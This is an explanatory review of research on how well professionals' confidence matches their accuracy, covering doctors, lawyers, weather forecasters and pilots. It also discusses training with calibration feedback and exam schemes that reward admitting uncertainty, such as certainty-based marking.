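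Confidence and correctness agreed only mildly in every group, slightly more among the students than the faculty and least among the residents. When the two disagreed, the students were overconfident 25% of the time, the residents 41% and the faculty 36%; the rest of the time, they doubted a correct answer. Needless doubt may lead only to a phone call or an hour with a textbook. Overconfidence is more dangerous because doctors who wrongly believe they are right won't know to seek help, as *You think the diagnosis is correct but are you right about being right* points out in Today's Hospitalist. The residents' result is the most worrying, since hospitals are just beginning to let them work alone.

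Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested 118 US general internists on two easier and two harder cases. The doctors got 55% of the easier diagnoses right and 6% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read that scale as a probability, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

Those figures probably overstate the problem. The doctors did not rate their confidence as a probability, and a rare disease that closely resembles a common one gives little sign that the case is hard. Four written cases are a small sample of a doctor's work. But the doctors' confidence did affect what they would have done next, since more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. On the harder cases, doctors asked for more reference materials but generally not for more tests or consultations, according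 to CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the insurer that covers Harvard's hospitals.

Long experience in medicine may also do little to help doctors judge their own skill at an unfamiliar procedure. *Does general experience affect self-assessment?* (2018) compared 18 family medicine faculty with 19 first-year residents at a workshop on pessary care, a routine gynaecological procedure. Before the workshop, confidence did not correlate significantly with performance in either group (0.25 for the faculty and 0.15 for the residents). Afterwards the faculty's correlation was 0.60, but the change was not statistically significant. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage in the faculty's self-assessment.

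Other diagnostic studies have mixed results. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, the more experienced optometrists were more confident, which is justified only if they were also right more often. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear disease, the most experienced doctors were both the most confident and the most accurate. This does not show that they were better calibrated, because confidence and accuracy can rise by the same amount. A doctor who goes from 60% right and 70% confident to 80% right and 90% confident is much more accurate but just as overconfident as before.

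In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, the years of experience of rheumatologists, who treat joint diseases, had no relation to whether they found the correct diagnosis. On average, they gave themselves a 61% chance of being right when the correct diagnosis was among their top three, and 55% when it was not. The correct diagnosis was in their top three only 42% of the time, so they were overconfident by roughly 15 points even if any top-three listing counts as being right.

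Confidence also seems to depend partly on the person. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, people who were confident about one of seven cases tended to be confident about the others, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.73. Some may have been more confident because they knew more. But if a doctor is about equally confident in every case, seeing more cases will not make that confidence more accurate unless something about the results prompts a change.

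Not every group is overconfident. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination Among Anaesthesiology and Reanimation Residents* found that residents got 81% of the items right but marked only 64% of their answers as confident. The paper calls this underconfidence, which is a little unfair, because a resident who was 70% sure and did not claim to be confident counted as having no confidence at all. The confident answers were right 91% of the time and the others 63%, so the residents were good at distinguishing answers they were likely to have right from those they were less likely to have right. Still, half of them were confident in at least one wrong answer.

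### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

The best evidence on lawyers comes from real cases. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked US lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, name the minimum result that would count as a win, and give the probability of doing at least that well. After the case ended, the researchers asked for the result and compared it with the original goal. They also asked the lawyers whether they had met their goal, without reminding them what it was. Of the 859 lawyers who made a forecast, 481 completed the study. Most of the others dropped out because their trials were postponed.

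| Lawyers | Average forecast | Met the goal | Believed they had met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 57% | 66% |
| Civil, for the plaintiff | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil, for the defendant | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Criminal, for the prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal, for the defence | 50% | 44% | 60% |

The average overconfidence of 7 points combines larger errors in opposite directions. Lawyers who gave themselves a chance of 45% or less predicted 27% on average but succeeded 48% of the time. Those who gave themselves 86% or more succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Confident lawyers did succeed more often than doubtful ones, but both groups should have given less extreme numbers.

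More experienced lawyers did not appear better calibrated. Lawyers with up to ten years in practice forecast, on average, a 65% chance of meeting their goals and met 57% of them. Those with more than ten years forecast 63% and met 55%. Senior lawyers may take harder cases, which could hide some improvement, and years in practice are a crude measure of experience with a particular kind of case. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a Dutch study of criminal lawyers in which specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners, but years of practice did not help.

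Lawyers' work probably contributes to their overconfidence, since they have to argue for one side and clients like a confident lawyer. In experiments, even students assigned at random to one side of a dispute tend to overestimate the strength of that side's case. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried to counter this by asking some lawyers, before they forecast their chances of success, to list reasons they might fail. Eighteen declined to give any. The group's average forecast was 64%, the same as the other lawyers', and they were no better calibrated overall.

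The last column of the table suggests why experience may not correct the error. The lawyers had predicted success 64% of the time, and afterwards they believed they had succeeded 66% of the time, so anyone who relied on their memory would conclude that they forecast almost perfectly. Two-thirds of those who had missed their goal were pleased with the result. Some may have had good reason, because a modest settlement can be a good result if the case turns out to be weaker than it looked. But lawyers who change their goal afterwards cannot learn from having missed the original one.

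### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of professionals with well-calibrated confidence. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that the US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviews results from US programmes and concludes that forecasters can give such probabilities reliably, which in meteorology means that the probabilities are calibrated.

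Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked more than 470,000 of the National Weather Service's next-day rain forecasts from 2008 to 2010. In the cooler half of the year, the average forecast was 20%, and it rained 22% of the time. In the warmer half, the figures were 19% and 22%. Forecasts made three days ahead were too low by 5 or 6 percentage points. The service generally did not display probabilities of 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted missing figures as zero, which probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

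These averages are weaker evidence than they look, since a forecaster who said 22% every day would match them almost exactly. To show calibration across the range, it must also rain on about 10% of the days given a 10% forecast, and likewise for 50% and 90%. Modern forecasters also work from computer predictions, so their success does not come from human judgement alone.

### Two conditions for trusting a confident expert

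Why might forecasters learn what lawyers do not? Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the successes of experts such as firefighters. In Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Applied to confidence, their argument runs as follows:

1. The task must have regular cues, meaning signs that go reliably with particular outcomes.
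2. The practitioner must have had enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.
3. A practitioner's confident judgement therefore deserves trust only where both conditions hold.

The conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. Kahneman and Klein proposed them for skilled intuition, and they do not regard confidence as a reliable sign of that skill. People who lack it can feel just as sure, because a coherent story is convincing even when the evidence is poor. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an opinion by the kind of task and the person's history of learning it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also describe a consensus among researchers that such expertise develops only under particular conditions.

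Landing a plane meets both conditions. The look of the runway, the airspeed and the rate of descent are regular cues, and the pilot finds out within seconds how the landing went. We expect pilots to become good at landing and to sense when an approach is going wrong.

The decision to fly on towards bad weather is different, even for the same pilot. The student from Blackpool had found better weather after each detour, so experience on that flight taught him that carrying on was safe. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for situations in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the infection he was predicting.

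When doctors hand a patient on to another team, their diagnosis often meets the first condition, regularity, but not the second, feedback. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine fairly regular, and many illnesses have recognizable signs. An emergency doctor, though, may send a patient to a ward in the evening and never hear what the ward team found. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians* described going back to patients' records to find out whether they had been right. One said it takes a lot of wading to find the point at which the correct diagnosis emerges, and another said the answer sometimes never becomes clear.

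Missing feedback can make people overconfident. Suppose a doctor makes 1,000 diagnoses and gets 100 wrong, but hears about only 20 of the errors because the other 80 patients go elsewhere or recover anyway. If the doctor takes silence to mean success, their success rate will seem to be 98% when it is actually 90%. More years of the same work would make the doctor more certain of the 98% figure.

A settled lawsuit may not meet the first condition, and it meets the second poorly. Some cases follow clear precedents, but others depend on a witness, a judge or the other side's finances. In Goodman-Delahunty's study, 59% of the cases settled. If a lawyer tells a client that they have a 70% chance of winning at trial and the client then settles, nobody will ever find out whether they would have won. The lawyer learns the size of the settlement, but that depends on both sides' beliefs about the trial,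 which may be equally mistaken.

These examples also suggest that a profession can be well calibrated on some tasks and badly calibrated on others. Kahneman and Klein call the usual pattern "fractionated expertise", meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting rain than hail. In an experiment in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73, Murphy and Winkler had 14 forecasters give the probability of rain at each of five gauges and anywhere in the area. Rain somewhere in the area is always at least as likely as rain at any one of its gauges, but on 59 of 770 occasions the forecasters gave the area a lower probability than a gauge. They were used to giving probabilities for rain at a point but not for a whole area.

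### Stating numbers and keeping score

Besides getting quick, clear outcomes, the forecasters put a number on their confidence every time, which may also help explain their success. Those numbers can be compared with the weather. A pilot finds out how every landing went but does not normally state a 90% chance of a good one beforehand, so there is no forecast to correct.

The FAA project provides some support for this objection. Its trainee pilots had seen the results of their manoeuvres throughout training and still could not predict their errors on the test flight. This is weak evidence, however, because the pilots differed little in skill.

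Forecasters had records of their own accuracy early on. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) cites a 1967 memorandum on using one region's verification printouts to improve its rain forecasts. But these records had not settled how forecasters improve, since Murphy and Winkler listed forecasters' use of feedback among the subjects that still needed experiments.

Forecasters also differ from lawyers in ways unrelated to feedback. A lawyer can work harder on a case and may overestimate how much that will help, whereas forecasters can't influence the weather. They also have no client who wants a particular result, so they have much less reason than a lawyer to hope for one. They do face some outside pressure. About half of those in Murphy and Winkler's survey said that their impressions of how the public understood the probabilities affected them.

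The two professions differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. To find out, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only the feedback. Benson and Önkal did this in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, and found that showing people how their stated probabilities compared with what happened improved their calibration.

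## Feedback that improves confidence judgements

In Benson and Önkal's experiment, participants forecast football results in four sessions of 55 forecasts each and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback, which compared their stated probabilities with the results, worked mainly by making them less overconfident. Participants who received feedback on their resolution instead did not improve on any measure, as Stone and Opel (2000) note in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*.

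A doctor who finds out that only 60% of their "80% sure" diagnoses were right can say 60% next time. But if they find out that they are just as confident in their wrong diagnoses as in their right ones, they still don't know which diagnoses to doubt. To work that out, they probably need to learn more about the illnesses.

### Calibration feedback and teaching in the laboratory

The best-known training experiments are in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). In the first, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. After each session, they received a graph of their calibration and discussed it with a researcher for five to ten minutes. They became much better calibrated, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions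 had the same result. However, the two experiments trained only 24 people, and about a third of them used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

One session of feedback may be enough because there is often only one thing to learn, and further sessions mostly repeat it. Someone who has said "90%" fifty times and been right 35 times can see at once that they are right only 70% of the time when they say "90%".

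Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback with teaching about the subject. They recruited 84 students who knew little about art and showed them 100 slides of artworks, half of them easy to date and half hard. For each slide, the students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two named periods. Then 29 of them received calibration feedback, which was a graph of their own answers, a few minutes of explanation, and advice to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the typical features of each period and practised on 20 of the earlier slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. Finally, everyone judged 100 new slides.

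| Group and slides | Average confidence, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, hard slides | 75% → 69% | 56% → 58% |
| Calibration feedback, easy slides | 77% → 72% | 73% → 75% |
| Art history lecture, hard slides | 75% → 90% | 57% → 71% |
| Art history lecture, easy slides | 78% → 92% | 74% → 81% |
| No training, hard slides | 77% → 77% | 58% → 60% |
| No training, easy slides | 80% → 82% | 75% → 79% |

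(The confidence figures are the reported accuracy plus the reported overconfidence.)

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides from 19 points to 11. The lecture made the students much more accurate, but their confidence rose at least as much. On the easy slides, accuracy rose by 7 points and confidence by 14, so the students became more overconfident.

The lecture also improved resolution on the hard slides, and calibration feedback did not. But Stone and Opel measured resolution by how well the students' probabilities separated later works from earlier ones, and learning some art history improves that. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the students became better at noticing which of their own answers were doubtful.

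Both kinds of training improved the Brier score on the hard slides, for different reasons. Before training, all three groups averaged about 0.29, so they would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Calibration feedback lowered the score to 0.26, and the lecture lowered it to 0.23. If the aim is only a better overall score, teaching the subject may therefore work better, even though it leaves people overconfident.

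### Why teaching can raise confidence faster than accuracy

Stone and Opel suspect that their teaching was partly to blame. The lecturer presented the features of each period as fairly firm rules, and students may have expected to get nearly every slide right once they had learned them. The students knew they had learned something but had no way of finding out how much. It was reasonable for them to become more confident, but they overestimated how much they had learned.

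Lichtenstein and Fischhoff got a different result in an earlier experiment. They taught people to tell European from American handwriting by giving them samples to study, without any rules. Trained people got 71% right, compared with 51% for untrained people, and were less overconfident. Perhaps people who have to work out their own rules trust those rules less. But that explanation came after the results, and the two experiments differ in other ways.

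Extra information can also raise confidence even when it is of little use. In a 1965 study, Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and psychology students more and more details about a patient's life and asked them difficult questions about him. Their accuracy hardly changed, but they became steadily more confident.

Stone and Opel point out that medical students learn the signs of each illness but get little help turning that knowledge into probabilities, whereas weather forecasters learn both their subject and how to turn what they know into probabilities. This gap in medical training could help explain why the residents in Friedman's study were overconfident more often than the students, although nobody has tested that explanation on the residents.

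### Is it only a general lowering of confidence?

Most of the people who received calibration feedback on the art slides improved by giving up extreme confidence judgements. They mostly stayed between 30% and 70%, while the other groups chose 0% or 100% more often than anything else. Someone can make this change without getting better at telling which answers are wrong.

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* gives stronger evidence for this objection. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. The course includes six practice tests with feedback and teaches two techniques. In the first, the analyst imagines a choice between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning it on the spin of a wheel whose chance of paying out equals their stated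 confidence. The analyst should lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel and raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer. In the second, the analyst assumes that the answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

The tests asked about the populations of cities. In one task, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Over the two tests, only about 56% of the ranges contained it, so the analysts were very overconfident, but the course reduced their overconfidence. In the other task, they judged statements true or false and said how sure they were. They were underconfident on this task before the course and more underconfident after it, because they had become less sure of their answers while their accuracy had not improved.

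If the analysts had learned to monitor themselves better, their confidence on the true-or-false questions should have gone up. Those who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence, and note that it warned much more about overconfidence than about underconfidence. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking a similar test twice.

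Lowering confidence across the board can still be useful. Clark, the imaginary resident who was 14 points overconfident, could learn this from calibration feedback and take 14 points off every judgement. Clark would then say 86% for the 60 cases in which 90% of the diagnoses are right, and 46% for the 40 cases in which 40% are right. The Brier score would improve from 0.172 to 0.152, almost as good as Baker's, although Clark's resolution would not change. In a hospital where residents must call when they are less than 50% sure, Clark would now call in all 40 doubtful cases instead of none of them.

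The correction works because Clark could already tell the two groups of cases apart. Adams says 70% about every case, so lowering that figure would still leave Adams calling about every patient or none. Clark's correction also fits only cases of similar difficulty. If Clark moved to a clinic where 84% of Clark's diagnoses were right and kept the same habits, the 14-point cut would make Clark 14 points underconfident.

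### Does the improvement carry over to new tasks?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested their trained participants on other tasks that required probabilities. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The intelligence analysts' results are just as discouraging, because both of their tasks drew on much the same knowledge of cities.

It is also uncertain how well calibration feedback works without a person to explain it. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which participants judged which of two cities had the larger population. One group learned whether each answer was right. Another also received a score that depended on their confidence and, after each block of questions, learned how over- or underconfident they had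 been. Neither group became better calibrated. Martin and Mandel note that the methods that have worked usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced trainer. In the older experiments, the few minutes of conversation about the graph may have produced much of the improvement. Those experiments were also small, so they may have exaggerated the effect.

Little is known about how long any improvement lasts. *Developing expert political judgment*, an article on forecasting tournaments, criticizes earlier training research for using students who had little reason to care about the task and for running single sessions, which cannot show whether people keep their gains.

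### Trials with medical trainees

Medical teachers can easily give outcome feedback by telling a trainee the correct diagnosis. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this makes residents' confidence more accurate. Sixty-nine first-year general practice residents in Rotterdam each diagnosed 12 difficult written cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. After each case, 34 randomly chosen residents saw the correct diagnosis next to their own, while the other 35 went straight to the next case.

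The feedback did not improve calibration. Both groups got a little over 40% of the diagnoses right and were somewhat overconfident, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. In the cases that residents had diagnosed correctly, the feedback group was more underconfident. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that residents who had just seen their mistakes became more cautious about everything.

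The average ratings fit that explanation. Residents without feedback rated their confidence at 6.5 for correct diagnoses and 5.3 for wrong ones, a gap of 1.2 points. With feedback, the ratings were 5.9 and 5.1, a gap of 0.8. Feedback lowered confidence mostly in correct diagnoses, so the residents' resolution may have got slightly worse. Kuhn and colleagues compared the correct cases only after seeing the main result, so that finding is tentative and needs further research.

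This trial is weak evidence against calibration feedback, because the residents never received any. They had to notice for themselves how their confidence compared with their results, from at most 11 cases. The cases also had little in common, so finding out that a rash was scarlet fever would not much help a resident judge whether a tremor was caused by multiple sclerosis.

In an earlier trial, the same kind of feedback improved calibration on easy cases. But if nearly every diagnosis is right, a doctor can become better calibrated just by being more confident about all of them. Together, the two trials suggest that doctors respond to feedback by raising or lowering their confidence in all their diagnoses.

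Feedback seems to help more when the cases have something in common. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) gave Dutch medical students about to start their clinical internships 20 chest X-rays, each with the same five possible diagnoses. The students were randomly assigned to receive no feedback, to learn only whether they were right, or to receive the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognize it. They all then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. Of the 125 students, 116 finished.

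| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Confidence on the new X-rays | Accuracy on the new X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 49% |
| Right or wrong | 64% | 65% |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 64% | 68% |

Students' confidence also tracked their accuracy more closely with feedback, but the relationship was still loose. Differences in confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy without feedback, 12% with right-or-wrong feedback and 19% with explanations. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the students became better at judging themselves or at reading X-rays. For the harder X-rays, feedback made no difference to calibration, though the final test included only two of them.

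Here accuracy rose faster than confidence, unlike in the art history lecture. One possible reason is that these students kept seeing their mistakes while they learned, so they had some idea of how much they still did not know. The task also nearly met Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because it had regular cues to learn and gave quick feedback each time.

### Watching recordings of known quality

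Right and wrong are less clear when the task is to examine a patient or break bad news. A trainee who rates their own performance at four out of five may have seen what they did but not know what a five looks like. Teachers can show trainees a recording of their own performance along with recordings that experts have already rated, so that they have a standard to compare themselves with.

The evidence that feedback improves confidence judgements is promising but thin. Zheng, He and Lei (2024) reviewed 39 studies in *Informing factors and outcomes of self-assessment practices in medical education*. In one, Hawkins and colleagues found that students could rate their clinical skills more accurately after watching both their own video and benchmark videos. They argued that inexperienced students without explicit standards make up their own. Two other studies suggest that watching one's own video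 may not be enough, although several were more favourable to video in general. Zheng and colleagues excluded studies that only measured the accuracy of self-ratings, so they may have missed some relevant evidence.

These recordings would mainly help trainees judge work they have already finished. A trainee who has learned what a good consultation looks like may recognize sooner that their own is going badly, but they would have to notice this while talking to the patient. More feedback does not necessarily help either. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of medical students whose self-assessments were no more accurate after two and a half years of practice and feedback. In another study, students who received good-quality praise tended to overrate themselves, while those who received good-quality criticism were more accurate.

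### Predicting exam marks

University courses allow researchers to follow the same people for months. *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course* describes about 300 students who predicted their marks just before each of four exams. On the first exam, they expected 85% on average and got 71%. By the last, they underestimated their marks by about 2 points. The weakest quarter overestimated by 32 points on the first exam and by 6 on the last, because they both predicted lower marks and earned higher ones. About 5% of the students were wrong by at least 10 points on every exam, and these students were among the weakest.

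There was no control group, so the students may have improved just by getting used to the exams. The following semester, the instructor added two short discussions before the first exam. In one, students estimated how they had done on a pretest and then saw the real results. While 57% thought they had scored above 70%, only 11% had. In the other, the instructor urged them to test themselves instead of rereading their notes. This class overestimated its first exam mark by 3.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the same instructor's previous class. Most of that difference came from higher marks, which averaged 78% instead of 71%, rather than from lower estimates.

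In *Changes in metacognitive monitoring accuracy in an introductory physics course*, Morphew (2020) ran a randomized trial of feedback on students' exam predictions. Before each of four exams, 284 physics students predicted their marks, with a chance of winning $30 if they came within three points. After each exam, half of them received an email giving their mark, their prediction and whether they had guessed too high or too low. The others received only their marks.

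The emails made no detectable difference on the first three exams. On the final, students who had received them were slightly more overconfident, and the difference was concentrated in the weaker half of the class. In the lowest quarter, students with feedback overestimated by 26 points and those without it by 18. The emails clearly did not help weak students, but the evidence that they affected weak and strong students differently was only borderline, so it is too early to say that such feedback harms weak students.

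The order of the exams may have contributed. The third was the easiest, with an average mark of 79%, and many students' predictions were nearly right. The final was much harder, with an average of 65%. Students who had just read that their predictions were good may have seen less reason to lower their expectations. A researcher who had stopped after the third exam might have concluded that the whole class was getting better at predicting its marks.

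About one student in nine became clearly more accurate over the course, and these students came from every ability group. The emails did not affect which students improved. Morphew suggests that students often predict the mark they want, which would explain why seeing their earlier marks does not change their predictions much. They also lost no marks for a bad prediction, so they could predict the mark they hoped for without penalty. Miller and Geraci had better results with similar feedback in a psychology course, where the weak students' predictions improved even though their marks did not.

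Some of the weakest students' apparent overconfidence is regression to the mean, as it was in the original Dunning–Kruger graph. Regression cannot explain the difference between Morphew's two groups, because he assigned students to them at random. Students who predict badly may also know that they are guessing. *Metacognitive awareness as measured by second-order judgements* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2020) asked 251 Dutch university students to estimate their mark after an exam and say how sure they were of the estimate. Students whose estimates were further off tended to be somewhat less sure of them (a correlation of −0.20), whatever their marks. A teacher who asks only for a predicted mark will not find out how sure the student is of it.

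### Debriefing airline crews

In line-oriented flight training (LOFT), airline crews fly a realistic trip in a simulator and deal with problems that arise on the way. Afterwards, the crew and the instructor discuss how it went, especially how the pilots communicated, shared the work and made decisions. The instructor is supposed to let the crew analyse their own performance first and help them with questions. For example, an instructor who thinks the crew diverted too late might first ask when each pilot began to consider diverting. The answers could reveal that one pilot had been worried for ten minutes without mentioning it.

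Dismukes, McDonnell and Jobe, in *Facilitating LOFT Debriefings*, analysed 36 of these debriefings at five US airlines and developed scales to rate how well the instructor drew the crew out and how deeply the crew took part. In a NASA report on the research, Dismukes, Jobe and McDonnell conclude that this approach can lead crews to analyse themselves in more depth. But instructors varied dramatically in how well they used it, and crews readily answered questions but didn't really lead the discussion. Dismukes and colleagues recommend more hands-on training for instructors.

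These studies show that good questions can elicit self-evaluation, but not that crews became better at it. Testing that would require comparing crews' self-ratings with independent ratings and checking whether the two were closer on a later flight. The researchers also did not randomly assign instructors to question or lecture, and a talkative crew may make any instructor look skilled. Another problem, according to one medical study in the review by Zheng and colleagues, is that unprepared learners who have to assess themselves before hearing the teacher's view may say what they think the teacher wants to hear.

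| Kind of feedback | What it improves | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | Reduces overconfidence; no good evidence that it improves resolution | Moderate: several laboratory experiments agree, but two large recent ones found no benefit, and gains carry over poorly |
| Outcome feedback | Accuracy, when cases have enough in common; calibration only sometimes | Mixed: randomized trials with medical trainees disagree |
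| Teaching the subject | Accuracy and resolution, sometimes at the cost of more overconfidence | Moderate for accuracy; the effect on confidence varies with the teaching |
| Own recording plus benchmark recordings | Ratings of one's own finished performance | Weak: few studies |
| Comparing predicted with actual exam marks | Predictions in some courses, with some weak students not improving | Mixed: no benefit in a randomized trial of 284 students |
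| Crew-led debriefing | Depth of the crew's self-analysis | Weak: observational studies that did not test accuracy |

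## Exams that give credit for admitting ignorance

The physics students in Morphew's trial were not penalized for predicting a mark they were unlikely to get. Examiners can give candidates a reason to be honest by making their marks depend on how sure they say they are. Most multiple-choice exams instead encourage guessing, because a right answer earns a mark while a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing.

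A blind guess on a question with five options earns a fifth of a mark on average. Suppose two candidates each know the answers to 100 questions out of 200. The one who guesses the other 100 scores 120 on average, while the one who leaves them blank scores 100. If the pass mark is 60%, the guesser passes about half the time and the one who leaves blanks always fails.

### When a guess is worth making

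Examiners can discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, "don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* marks. A candidate whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect:

Expected mark from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is more than the zero for "don't know" only if:

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

The confidence threshold is the probability of being right above which answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and students should always answer. A penalty of 1 mark puts it at 50%, and a penalty of 4 marks puts it at 80%. Examiners can also choose a threshold, *t*, and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). If they want students to answer only when they are at least 95% sure, they must deduct 19 marks for a wrong answer. The same arithmetic applies to a language model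 that can decline to answer, so developers can use it in training.

Formula scoring, the usual way to penalize wrong answers, takes off much less. On a question with *n* options, a wrong answer normally loses 1/(*n* − 1) marks, which is a quarter of a mark with five options and a full mark on a true-or-false question. The threshold is then 1/*n*, the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guesses therefore gain nothing on average, but a candidate who can rule out even one option should answer. Choosing "don't know" reduces the role of luck, but candidates have no reason to expect a higher mark from it.

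If pass marks are properly adjusted, penalties for wrong answers also make no difference to who passes unless candidates react to them. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated exams in which everyone answered every five-option question. They set each pass mark at the score expected of someone who knows half the answers, which was 60% with no penalty, 50% with formula scoring and 20% when each wrong answer lost a full mark. Exactly the same simulated candidates passed under all three methods.

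### Marks that depend on certainty

Certainty-based marking lets candidates state how sure they are of an answer, whereas a "don't know" option only lets them answer or abstain. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes a version with three levels of certainty, developed at University College London (UCL).

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | At 70% sure | At 90% sure |
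|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *p* | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4*p* − 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9*p* − 6 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The expected mark at level 2 is 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2. This is more than the *p* expected at level 1 when *p* is above 2/3. At level 3 it is 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 9*p* − 6, which is more than 4*p* − 2 when *p* is above 4/5. A student who is 70% sure should therefore choose level 2, and one who is 90% sure should choose level 3. As with the Brier score, students get the best expected mark by reporting their confidence honestly. A wrong guess at level 1 still loses no marks, but the student has to admit that it is a guess.

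The teaching software Moodle includes this scheme. Its guide, *Using certainty-based marking*, explains that the certainty levels do not rely on words such as "sure" because people understand those words differently. Students instead choose a level based on the marks attached to it.

Early results suggested that students could use the levels well. In 107 voluntary practice sessions on true-or-false questions in physiology, students got 56% of their level 1 answers right, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure falls within the range where that level gives the highest expected mark. These are averages, though, and in four of the sessions the student was clearly overconfident at level 3.

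UCL later used the scheme in exams that counted. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 exams for first- and second-year medical students, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 candidates. The students had practised the scheme beforehand. Reliability, a measure of how consistently the questions rank the candidates, was 92.4% with certainty-based marks and 88.7% with a plain count of right answers. The improvement was largest in the bottom third of each class, where examiners have to decide who fails.

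A stable taste for risk could also raise reliability, because a bold student may be bold on every question. There is little sign of this in Gardner-Medwin's figures. Certainty-based scores on the odd- and even-numbered questions correlated at 0.859, and simple counts of correct answers correlated at 0.814. If both kinds of score measured the same ability and certainty-based marking only reduced the effect of luck, a certainty-based score on one half should correlate with a simple count on the other at about 0.836 (the square root of 0.859 × 0.814). The actual correlation was close to this, at 0.829.

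However, this analysis used adjusted marks. When a student's answers at one confidence level were right too often or too rarely for that level, Gardner-Medwin re-marked them at the level that matched their accuracy, which would hide some of the effect of boldness or caution. The adjustment added more than 2% to the score on 18% of papers because of underconfidence, but on only 3.1% because of overconfidence. Most studies of confidence find more overconfidence than underconfidence. Practice may have taught some of these students not to be overconfident, and the prospect of losing six marks may have made others too cautious.

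Another study supports the second explanation. Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, analysed six exams that used a related scheme, taken by 334 first-year physiotherapy students. The students claimed too little certainty on questions they were likely to get right and too much on questions they were likely to get wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to avoid risk when they will probably gain and take it when they will probably lose. But they estimated each student's chance of success with a statistical model, so the same pattern could appear if students were simply unsure which questions were hard for them.

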